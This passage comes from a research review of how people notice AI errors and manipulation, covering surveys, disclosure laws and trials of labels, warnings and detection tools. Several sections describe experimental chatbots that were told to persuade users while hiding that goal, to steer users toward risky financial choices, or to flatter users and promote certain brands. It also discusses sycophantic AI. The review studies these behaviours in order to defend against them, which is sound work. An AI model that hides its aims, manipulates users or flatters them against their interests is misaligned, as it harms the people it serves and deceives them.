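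Self-reports miss every error that people fail to notice. Haner reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. This could mean that users are alert, or that chatbots make many mistakes. Suppose that a share e of answers is wrong, that a user notices a share s of the wrong ones, and that she reads n answers. The probability that she notices at least one error is

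P = 1 − (1 − es)ⁿ

If a chatbot gets 5% of its answers wrong and a user notices a fifth of the errors, the probability that she notices at least one error in 50 answers is about 39%. It rises to about 64% if she notices twice as many of the errors or the chatbot makes twice as many, and to almost the same figure if she reads twice as many answers. We could not tell from a survey that recorded such a rise whether her vigilance had improved. To find out, researchers would have to give users answers they had already checked for accuracy.

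*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes the largest recent survey of young people, a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the researchers could not tell which came first. Asking an AI for advice is now common at this age, but this survey also did not measure how often young people followed the advice or what they did to check it. A single survey also cannot show a trend.

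### Declaring the use of AI

There is more evidence that people disapprove of AI use than that they share a settled expectation about declaring it. *From political speeches to songs* (Kennedy, 2025) reports how Americans said they would react to learning that AI had been involved in seven kinds of work, including a speech, a song and a news article. Reactions leaned negative in all seven, though many people had no opinion. The objections were to the use of AI rather than to its concealment.

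Much of the discomfort seems to be about whether a human is in charge. In the six-country survey, 21% were comfortable with news made mostly by AI under human oversight, and 43% with news made mostly by a human with some help from AI. Yam and colleagues found that 60% of Americans were uncomfortable with AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and that most people wanted a human to review its work. People therefore have fairly clear expectations about human responsibility, but less confidence that anyone meets them. Only 33% thought journalists always or often checked AI output before publishing it.

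Labels are not yet a routine part of reading the news. In 2025, 19% of people in the six countries saw AI labels on news daily, although 77% used news daily. In 2026, an average of 24% across nine countries had seen a label on AI-made content in the past week (Simon, 2026, *AI is becoming an information gateway*). We can't tell from these figures whether exposure rose or fell, because the questions differ and the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) added Australia, Finland and Norway to the original six countries. People may also overlook labels, as many of Salvi and colleagues' readers apparently did.

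Only about 15% of respondents said they often or always suspected that a news outlet had used AI without saying so, ranging from around 10% in Japan and the European countries to 30% in Argentina. This lack of suspicion may be reasonable for established newspapers, but it would be a mistake to extend it to anonymous posts.

The Reddit experiment is the best observed case of people punishing undeclared use, but they could do so only because the researchers confessed. Where detection is unlikely, a norm of disclosure can work against itself. Suppose that admitting to AI use costs a writer 5 points of her readers' trust and that being caught hiding it costs her 20. If q is the chance of being caught, hiding it costs her 20q on average, so she gains from honesty only if

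20q > 5, or q > 25%

Readers can rarely recognise AI writing, and Röttger and colleagues found that undeclared help from AI made writers seem more trustworthy. Both facts make it harder to sustain a norm of disclosure. It would be easier if readers reacted mildly to an honest admission and harshly to concealment, but readers now generally dislike AI involvement and come close to penalising both.

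### Code words and call-back rules

The most useful new habits against impostors work without anyone having to recognise AI. In December 2024 the FBI advised families to agree on a secret word or phrase that a caller would have to give. Firms can use a call-back rule, which requires an employee who receives an urgent request for money to ring the person back on a number the firm already has.

Such a check can distinguish real callers from impostors far better than listening to the voice can. Suppose Maria's sister remembers the family word 90% of the time and an impostor knows it 2% of the time. If Maria trusts only callers who give the word, her sensitivity (d') is z(0.90) − z(0.02) ≈ 3.3, compared with about 0.5 for people trying to tell cloned voices from real ones. If half of all urgent requests for money in her sister's voice are scams, only about 2% of the callers who give the word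 are impostors.

These habits also solve a social problem. Asking a sister to prove who she is can sound like an accusation, and a junior employee may not dare to doubt the chief executive. When everyone has agreed to the rule beforehand, applying it implies nothing about the caller. The rule has to be a shared norm to work well, because one cautious family member can't demand a code word that nobody else has learned.

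We can't tell from official advice how many people follow it. To measure that, a survey would have to ask households repeatedly whether they have agreed on a code word, then ask each member separately to give it. For firms, records of calls made before large payments would be better evidence than written policies, because the pressure of an urgent request leads employees to skip the call.

### Laws on disclosure and professional titles

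Although customs are still settling, the European Union's AI Act already sets some rules for disclosure. Companies must design AI systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose it. The same applies to AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. The exception for reviewed text is consistent with surveys, where respondents seem to want a responsible human more than a label.

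Two California laws on how AI presents itself took effect on 1 January 2026. AB 489 extends the state's protection of health-care titles to companies that develop or deploy AI, and forbids them to use terms suggesting that an AI's advice comes from a licensed person. SB 243 requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI if a reasonable user could be misled, and to remind users known to be minors of this at least every three hours.

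AB 489 gives AI companies the same kind of reason to avoid false titles that people already have. The benefit may be modest, since participants in Landrum and colleagues' study trusted an "AI nurse" no more than they trusted ChatGPT. The benefit could be greater for people who are sceptical of medicine.

A law shows what legislators expect of companies, but it is not evidence that the public has a norm. Users may neither know about the law nor report violations. It also mainly binds companies that regulators can find and fine, which leaves out most people who clone voices.

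### Do people expect AI to follow human rules?

People expect different things of a friend, a boss and a shop assistant. Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues surveyed 432 American adults to test whether these expectations carry over to AI (*Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*). Participants imagined a world ten years ahead and considered seven relationships, including teacher and student, supervisor and assistant, and close friends. Some participants read about two humans, and others read about a human and a superintelligent AI. They rated how far each party should care for the other, have authority over the other, trade favours, or behave romantically.

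Participants wanted the human to have at least as much authority as the AI in nearly every relationship. They thought a human student, for example, should have authority equal to an AI teacher's. They also often resisted care between a human and an AI. But the norms they applied did not change completely for any relationship. Participants ruled out romance between teacher and student whether the teacher was a human or an AI, and they had similar views on romantic partners exchanging favours whether or not one partner was an AI.

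Insisting that authority belongs to humans could help people refuse an AI's orders, and it fits the finding that people discount AI supervisors. It protects them less against an AI's advice, since a student can believe whatever an AI teacher teaches even if she thinks it has no right to command her.

The ratings also describe what people think should happen in an imaginary future, not what people do now. A third of Gallup's young respondents had already used AI as a companion, regardless of older adults' views. Reinecke and colleagues' results are weaker evidence of a norm that people know they share than Niszczota and Antoniou's study of machines that divide money. Reinecke and colleagues asked participants for their own views, whereas Niszczota and Antoniou paid people to predict what others would consider appropriate.

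### Habits that may leak into human relations

How people deal with AI could in turn influence how they deal with each other. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, call this "norm leakage". Chatbots respond helpfully whether or not users are polite, so users learn to give short commands. The chatbots often agree and flatter, which rewards the habit. Gu and colleagues argue that, with enough practice, people may start to treat one another the same way.

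The best evidence comes from experiments by Tey and colleagues with 1,261 people. Everyone talked to the same AI model, but some believed it was a human called Alex. Those who knew it was an AI made more demands, and afterwards judged an unrelated person's work more harshly, by 0.24 standard deviations. This effect is small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who knew they had talked to an AI would be the harsher judge about 57% of the time. The comparison, as Gu and colleagues describe it, also doesn't show which group changed. A pleasant conversation with "Alex" may have made people kinder, while talking to an AI had no effect.

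Two other studies are more relevant to what keeps speakers honest. In economic games with 4,171 people, Harrell and Traeger found that participants cooperated less with humans after meeting bots that had refused to cooperate. Zhang and colleagues found that people whom an AI had treated unfairly were less willing to punish unrelated humans who did wrong. People deter liars partly by punishing them, so this could weaken their defence against dishonest humans. But these experiments used unfair and uncooperative machines, whereas the argument about flattery concerns machines that are too agreeable.

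Gu and colleagues expect habits to carry over more when talking to an AI resembles talking to a person, but people drop their manners with an AI because they know it isn't a person. This creates a tension in the theory, because leakage requires the AI to seem different enough for rudeness not to matter and similar enough for it to spread. People may keep their habits with AI separate from their habits with people, much as they speak differently to a dog and to a colleague.

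Gu and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all the evidence is short-term. A four-week study found that heavier users of AI socialised less with people, but it had no comparison group without AI. Text messaging was already making people more abrupt before chatbots arrived, and some users may even practise patience with an AI. Leakage is a reasonable hypothesis with some support for brief effects, but nobody has yet shown that it changes norms in a lasting way.

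### How children choose whom to believe

Psychologists have long had a simple way to test vigilance in children, which could show whether vigilance towards machines develops with age. *Development of strategic social information seeking* explains that in a selective-trust experiment, a child first observes two informants who differ in some way. One may name familiar objects correctly while the other calls a ball a shoe. Researchers then show the child an unfamiliar object and either have the child choose whom to ask for its name, or let both informants name it and see whose answer the child accepts.

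Even one mistake can be informative. Suppose a child thinks an informant is equally likely to be knowledgeable, and right 90% of the time, or to be guessing, and right half the time. After four correct answers, the probability that the informant is knowledgeable is about 91%. If one of the four was wrong, it is only

P = (0.9³ × 0.1) / (0.9³ × 0.1 + 0.5⁴) ≈ 54%

A child who asks the more accurate informant may be responding sensibly to accuracy, or may have preferred that informant from the start. To distinguish these, Guerrero, Sebastián-Enesco and colleagues (2020), in *(In)Sensitivity to Accuracy?*, had 114 primary-school children and 57 students choose between their teacher and the internet both before and after one of the two made a mistake.

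Preschool children already keep track of which people have been right, but findings on how they judge machines are less consistent. Studies that Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas cite found that young children favoured human informants over robots even when the humans had been inaccurate. In one of these studies, by Li and Yow, children at every age from three to five trusted an accurate robot about as much as an accurate human. After mistakes, the older children distrusted both equally, while the younger ones were vigilant towards the robot but too lenient towards the human. By contrast, Stower and colleagues reported that children tended to think artificial agents don't make errors, and preferred their guidance.

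Research by Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch, also cited by Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, found that as children grew older, they increasingly trusted voice assistants for facts and people for personal information. This is a sensible rule, but the children's choices were not linked to what they thought each source could know. A child who follows the rule without understanding the reason for it may not notice when an assistant is wrong about a fact.

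Chatbots converse like a person, have a machine's reputation for accuracy, and usually answer in writing, features that these experiments mostly tested separately. The written form may matter because children who can read tend to trust written information over what someone tells them. A chatbot can also explain away a mistake when a child points it out, which a scripted robot cannot do. The results with robots are therefore a poor guide to how a ten-year-old will treat a chatbot that has been wrong.

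### Adolescents and written errors

In *Trust issues*, Brown and Gummerum (2025) adapted the selective-trust method for 375 English adolescents. Each read two pairs of webpages, one pair on octopus intelligence and one on antibiotic resistance. In each pair, one page was accurate and the other contained four errors. The errors were spelling mistakes in one pair and factual or logical errors in the other. Participants then answered four questions on which the two pages disagreed, and later looked for the errors. The table gives results for those who had not first done an exercise on fake headlines. The exercise made no significant difference to whom participants trusted.

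| | Ages 11–16 | Ages 16–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes found, out of four | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Factual errors found, out of four | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Found no factual errors | 60% | 42% |
| Answers taken from the accurate page when the other had factual errors | No better than chance | 59% |

The older group did better with factual errors, but still not much better than the 50% that guessing would have produced. In earlier work by Einav and colleagues, children aged eight to ten avoided pages with spelling mistakes but not pages with false statements. Together, the studies suggest that young people first judge how a text looks and gradually learn to judge what it claims. The age comparison isn't exact, because the younger adolescents in Brown and Gummerum's study read simpler pages with somewhat different errors.

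Participants who found more factual errors also took more of their answers from the accurate page. This is how finding errors in what a source says should affect how much people trust it. But most participants did not mention accuracy when explaining their choices, and many talked about layout, colour or ease of reading.

Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas cite this study as evidence of how adolescents treat AI sources, but it tested ordinary webpages. It still gives some reason for concern about AI, because chatbots rarely make spelling mistakes and their false answers look as tidy as their true ones. Young readers who judge by appearance will see nothing wrong with the false answers. They would have to check the facts, and even the 18-year-olds in the study did that only slightly better than chance.

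Differences other than age also matter. According to *Emotional Intelligence and Adolescents' Use of Artificial Intelligence*, adolescents with higher emotional intelligence used AI less and trusted it less. The paper suggests that they are more careful, but the reason could equally be that they have people they would rather ask. To find out whether young people are learning to judge AI, researchers could test 13-year-olds on a mixture of true and false chatbot answers and repeat the test every few years with new 13-year-olds. If later groups did better, growing up could not explain the improvement.

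## Trials of labels, warnings and training

A remedy can protect people from manipulative chatbots simply by making them doubt every chatbot. Whether that helps depends on how many chatbots deserve the doubt. Suppose that a share q of AI advisers are manipulative, and that a manipulative adviser moves Maria's opinion 10 points in the wrong direction while an honest one moves it 10 points in the right direction. A warning that halves both effects saves her 5q points on average and costs her 5(1 − q), so it helps only if more than half of all advisers are manipulative. If the warning cost her just 1 point with an honest adviser, it would help whenever

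5q > 1 − q, or q > 17%

A warning may only make a reader doubt all messages more (a stricter criterion), or it may mostly improve her ability to tell misleading messages from honest ones (her sensitivity). Researchers have to test a remedy on both kinds of message to distinguish these effects, and few trials with AI have done so.

### Labels that say who wrote a message

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans each read a message GPT-4o had written in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Some read that an expert AI model had written the message, some that a human policy expert had, and others saw no label.

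The labels changed what people believed about the author but not how far the message persuaded them. About 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, and 89% of those who saw the human label believed that one. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points out of 100, with no significant differences between the groups. The increase with the AI label differed by only 0.1 points from the increase with no label, and the data rule out an effect of more than about 2 points either way. The AI label also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was.

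We would expect this if people judge policy arguments by their content, and it counts against a strong machine heuristic. It doesn't show that people were careless, because the researchers had corrected any factual errors, leaving nothing false to reject.

Earlier results were less consistent. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people rated arguments as less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. But people's ratings of an argument can differ from its effect on their opinions. In another study in the survey, people thought an adviser less competent once they knew it was an AI, yet were just as willing to use its advice. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels lowered perceived accuracy. Gallegos and colleagues found no such drop, possibly because their label described the AI as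 an expert.

A label can also mislead people about messages that don't carry it. In an experiment described in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), labels on AI-generated images made people less likely to believe the claims those images illustrated, whether true or false. The labels also made people more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images. People were treating the label as a sign of falsehood, which helps them tell true claims from false ones only where AI images accompany false claims more often than true ones.

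### Saying what the AI is trying to do

People who chat with an AI usually know what it is, so they learn little from a label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether it helps to reveal the AI's aim. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot instructed to argue for a policy using facts and evidence, and to conceal that goal. Opinions shifted by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no disclosure and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent AI label. Even without the label, at least 98% knew they were talking to an AI, and nearly 30% falsely remembered seeing one.

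A third group saw the label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, and their opinions shifted by only 6.3 points. They argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative, and supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot. The disclosure revealed both that the chatbot was meant to persuade them and that it had been told to hide this, so a campaign that declared its aim openly might lose less influence.

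Even a general warning helps people resist AI persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The researchers told some participants that people can instruct AI models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side. An AI then argued with each participant about politics. Participants who had been warned changed their attitudes an estimated 48% less. Also telling participants which side the AI would take had no significant further effect, perhaps because the AI's first reply made this obvious.

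The size of the effect is uncertain. Warnings reduced movement by an average of about 2 points out of 100, while people without a warning moved by about 8, which suggests a reduction closer to a quarter than a half. Neither fraction is exact, because the averages weight the experiments differently.

Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI and infer that the warning protects people specifically against persuasion. However, Musso and Kappes's investment experiments showed that stated trust poorly predicts how far people follow advice. Both studies used only chatbots meant to persuade, and many of the political questions had no right answer, so we can't tell whether warned participants became better at spotting weak arguments or just harder to persuade. Orchinik and Rand leave that question to future work.

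Warnings may be less effective against flattery. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner saying the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and others saw the same banner with a further warning about harm to their relationships and well-being. Both banners lowered trust in the chatbot and its perceived objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Neither significantly changed how far people thought they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends.

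Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change what people think of a flattering AI but not its influence on them, though the evidence for this gap is weaker than their paper's title suggests. The banners lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, and the data are compatible with reductions of up to about 0.2, which would be larger than the effects on trust. Still, there is good reason to expect warnings to work differently against flattery than against persuasion. Someone who learns that a chatbot is meant to change her mind can protect herself by keeping her original opinion, but this doesn't protect her from flattery if that opinion was wrong.

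### Warnings during the conversation

A warning can also identify manipulation as it happens. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone towards risky financial decisions. About half used an interface called DISARM, which warned them after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. DISARM also tagged suspect replies, and users could click to see the tactic and motive behind them. Beliefs shifted 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%.

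Although people learned about the chatbot's motives from DISARM, they showed no resistance in about 40% of their messages. When they did resist, they most often challenged the chatbot's facts or reasoning, which they did in 28% of their messages. They challenged its motives in fewer than 5%. The trial included no honest chatbot, so it can't show whether DISARM made people more discerning. It also doesn't separate the effect of the tags from that of the initial warning, and Orchinik and Rand's results suggest that a warning alone can have a substantial effect.

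The bigger obstacle is detecting the manipulation. DISARM used the chatbot's plan, which a manipulator would not share. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, two researchers agreed with each other only moderately, and an AI classifier agreed with them little more than by chance.

In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) used a classifier whose only input was the conversation. Their 150 participants planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot instructed to flatter them, favour certain brands and use other questionable tactics at set points. A cartoon dog barked when the classifier detected a tactic.

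| Help given | Followed the chatbot's steering |
|---|---|
| None | 72% |
| Briefing on the tactics beforehand | 60% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of a tactic | 59% |
| Warning during the conversation, easy to dismiss | 54% |
| Warning during the conversation, written reply required | 63% |

Only the warning that people could dismiss made a statistically significant difference compared with no help. With 30 people in each group, the differences among the four kinds of help could be due to chance. Following the chatbot wasn't always a mistake, since some of the "steering" was an ordinary suggestion after a compliment. The choice of hotel is a clearer test, because the chatbot promoted a hotel that was more expensive and had lower ratings. Half of the people without help chose it, compared with 13% of those who got the dismissible warning.

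People resisted without reporting that they had noticed anything. Participants could flag suspicious messages, but 80% never flagged any of the planned tactics, and the warnings did not significantly increase flagging. Experiments that count only the people who report manipulation, as several of those on hidden aims did, may therefore underestimate how many are on their guard.

The dog also barked at innocent messages. Among people who saw the dismissible warnings, the classifier caught about 87% of the planned tactics but also reacted to about 23% of the other replies. If one reply in 100 is manipulative in ordinary use, the probability that a warning is correct is

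P = (0.01 × 0.87) / (0.01 × 0.87 + 0.99 × 0.23) ≈ 4%

Users would soon learn to ignore the dog, or would come to distrust replies that deserved no suspicion.

### Tools for checking an answer

An interface can make an answer easier to check instead of judging it for the user. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people ask a supposed new health assistant a question. It always gave false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the false answers more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar explain that a conversational style suppresses the negative machine heuristic, which removes a reason for doubt.

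The assistant came with a small warning icon, a verification button that people had to click, a button they could choose to click, or nothing. According to McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, nearly half of the participants verified the answer when they had the choice. The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Some of those who chose to click may have been suspicious already, but this can't explain the drop among people who had to click.

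Half is a much higher rate than Ding and colleagues found for citations. Liao and Sundar's participants had only one answer to judge and a button made for the purpose, and they thought they were testing the product. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found that people still relied on chatbots' answers when they had fact-checking tools, and that checking depended on the user, as some always checked and others never did. An optional tool may therefore mainly help people who are already inclined to check.

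Liao and Sundar's assistant was never right, so their trial shows that verification lowers belief in false answers but cannot show whether it preserves belief in true ones. A tool that shows good evidence should do both. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research that tested both correct and incorrect suggestions. Explanations raised people's trust in both kinds, which means a more lenient criterion. Sources encouraged people to rely on the correct suggestions and discouraged them from accepting the incorrect ones, which means better sensitivity.

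The same paper cites evidence on adding hesitations to an AI's answers, the test Maynard proposed. People relied less on wrong answers that began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", although the effect depended on the wording. Hedges improve sensitivity only if the AI hedges more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Some interfaces withhold the AI's advice until the user has answered, which is one of several techniques that researchers call cognitive forcing. This lets people see where they disagree with the AI. Suppose again that the AI is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and Maria on 70%, with independent errors. If she answers first, she will disagree with it on 34% of the questions, including 7 of every 10 that it gets wrong. She can then find most of its errors by checking only the disagreements, which is about a third of the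 work. If she sees its answer first, she may never form her own opinion, and so may not know which answers to check.

Cognitive forcing has had mixed results so far. Research reviewed by Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that it reduced people's automatic acceptance of AI advice in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations did. But three such techniques failed among 373 people who judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, particularly among participants who don't enjoy thinking hard. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' own trial, participants had to write a reply after the chatbot's message, so the trial tested whether writing makes people reflect, not whether answering first helps.

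Jones and colleagues' participants answered before they talked to their adviser, but many still followed bad advice and gave up correct answers. In other trials described earlier, feedback and payment together helped people reject wrong advice without rejecting more of the right advice, so answering first may work better when people later learn who was right.

### Practice against manipulation

Inoculation, or prebunking, exposes people to a weakened example of manipulation and explains how it works before they meet the real thing. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in 1961 by analogy with vaccines. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a field experiment in which about 5.4 million YouTube users were shown 90-second videos about manipulation tactics such as scapegoating and false dichotomies. The paper argues that people likewise need to experience an AI's failures,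 not just hear about them.

Researchers have argued for several years over whether inoculation improves sensitivity (the ability to tell true news from false) or only makes people more sceptical. Stafford recounts the dispute in *Helping people spot misinformation*. Early studies mostly reported that people identified more false news after training, which would also happen if they called everything false. In 2023 Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed some of these studies with signal detection theory and found that training made people more inclined to call news false but did not improve their sensitivity. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* reached much the same conclusion from separate data on one training game.

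Supporters of inoculation replied with a larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 people. It found that both games and videos improved people's ability to tell misinformation from reliable information without making them more suspicious overall. A separate review of 42 studies, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, found that training lowered the credibility of false information by 0.36 standard deviations and raised that of real information by 0.20, whereas greater suspicion alone would have lowered both.

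The larger analysis makes it more likely that the improvement is real, though modest. But Stafford points out that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If their false headlines all showed unrealistically obvious signs of manipulation, pooling more experiments would not correct this bias.

The benefit also fades. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* describes five experiments that followed 11,759 people to find out how long the effects last. The main practical lesson is that memory boosters prolong them. By contrast, the trials of warnings about chatbots measured opinions immediately after the conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that people may stop responding to a disclosure after seeing it many times.

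It is unclear how well this training carries over from news to chatbots. The briefings in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' trial are a small direct test, and their effect fell just short of statistical significance. The content of the training also matters. In five studies with 7,286 people, cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, inoculation against emotional manipulation helped people recognise the manipulation, but helped them tell true from false only when the inoculation came with a reminder about accuracy.

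### Lessons about AI

AI literacy courses aim to teach how AI systems work and where they fail, but the evidence on these courses is limited and mixed. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson improved how students managed their use of AI in a science task. It also cites a 2025 trial which, according to its title, found that a short AI literacy lesson did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations. Students can learn to use a chatbot more thoughtfully and still lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer.

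Practising with an AI that corrects mistakes may not teach people to spot them alone. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged news more accurately with a chatbot's help, but over four weeks they got worse at judging it without help. Their unaided accuracy fell from one session to the next by about 8 percentage points in tests taken after using the AI, and by about 4 points in tests taken before. The researchers attribute part of the larger decline to dependence on the AI or tiredness.

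### Protecting the person or changing the system

Kubsch argues that protection should depend mainly on the person, because a safe classroom chatbot doesn't protect students when they use a different one at home. Kubsch makes the same objection to cognitive forcing, calling its protection "a walled garden" that ends when the learner leaves the system. People keep a habit of checking when they switch systems, and Kubsch would build that habit with support that teachers gradually withdraw.

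*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on the systems and the institutions around them. It proposes that AI agents carry secure credentials identifying their owner and model, and that signed records trace where each piece of content came from. It also proposes that an agent should be able to show the evidence for its conclusion and say what would change it. Salvi and colleagues address hidden motives more directly, suggesting that the law might require companies to separate recommendations from commercial aims and that independent auditors could inspect a chatbot's hidden instructions.

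Checking takes time, which favours the second approach. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers are wrong and a check catches half of the errors. Maria then has to check 40 answers, on average, to catch one mistake, which takes two hours at three minutes each. If developers reduce the error rate to 1%, she needs 200 checks and ten hours. As the system improves, it makes less sense for her to check everything, and she will be less practised at checking when it fails.

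Kubsch answers that vigilance requires only selective checking. People should check a claim more when it conflicts with what they know or when they can't relate it to anything they know, and they can take it to a textbook or a teacher. They also don't need to catch every error alone, since other people may catch what they miss. This reply is persuasive for scientists and classrooms, where others review the work, but weaker for someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom in private. Kubsch cites an audit in which physicians judged 5% to 13% of public chatbots' answers to patients' medical questions unsafe.

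Kubsch also accepts that people can check a claim only against what they already know, and that some people are more in the habit of checking than others. Introducing AI uniformly in schools could therefore widen the gap between well-prepared and poorly prepared students. This is the best argument for changing the AI system, because a safer chatbot also protects people who never check. For example, when Costello and colleagues instructed an AI to use only accurate claims, it became worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and its listeners needed no training.

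Manipulators won't voluntarily adopt any of these system-side measures. A credential shows who runs an agent, not whether its advice is good, and people may become less vigilant when they see one, as Ding and colleagues' participants did when they saw citations. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that people can ignore long explanations or trust the system too much because of them, and that tracking authorship could expose people to surveillance.

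The proposals by Marchal and colleagues would still help against impostors if honest systems routinely carried credentials, because a missing credential would then be a warning. Like a family code word, a credential would spare people from judging a voice or a writing style. People would still have to notice when it was missing, and Marchal and colleagues themselves call for education in epistemic vigilance.

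Kubsch says only that more trustworthy AI cannot be the whole answer, so the two sides differ mainly over which protection matters more. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure depended on both, since someone had to reveal the chatbot's instructions truthfully and readers had to take them into account. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit, because if a company misreported its chatbot's aim, even a well-trained reader could do little except check the content of the chatbot's answers.
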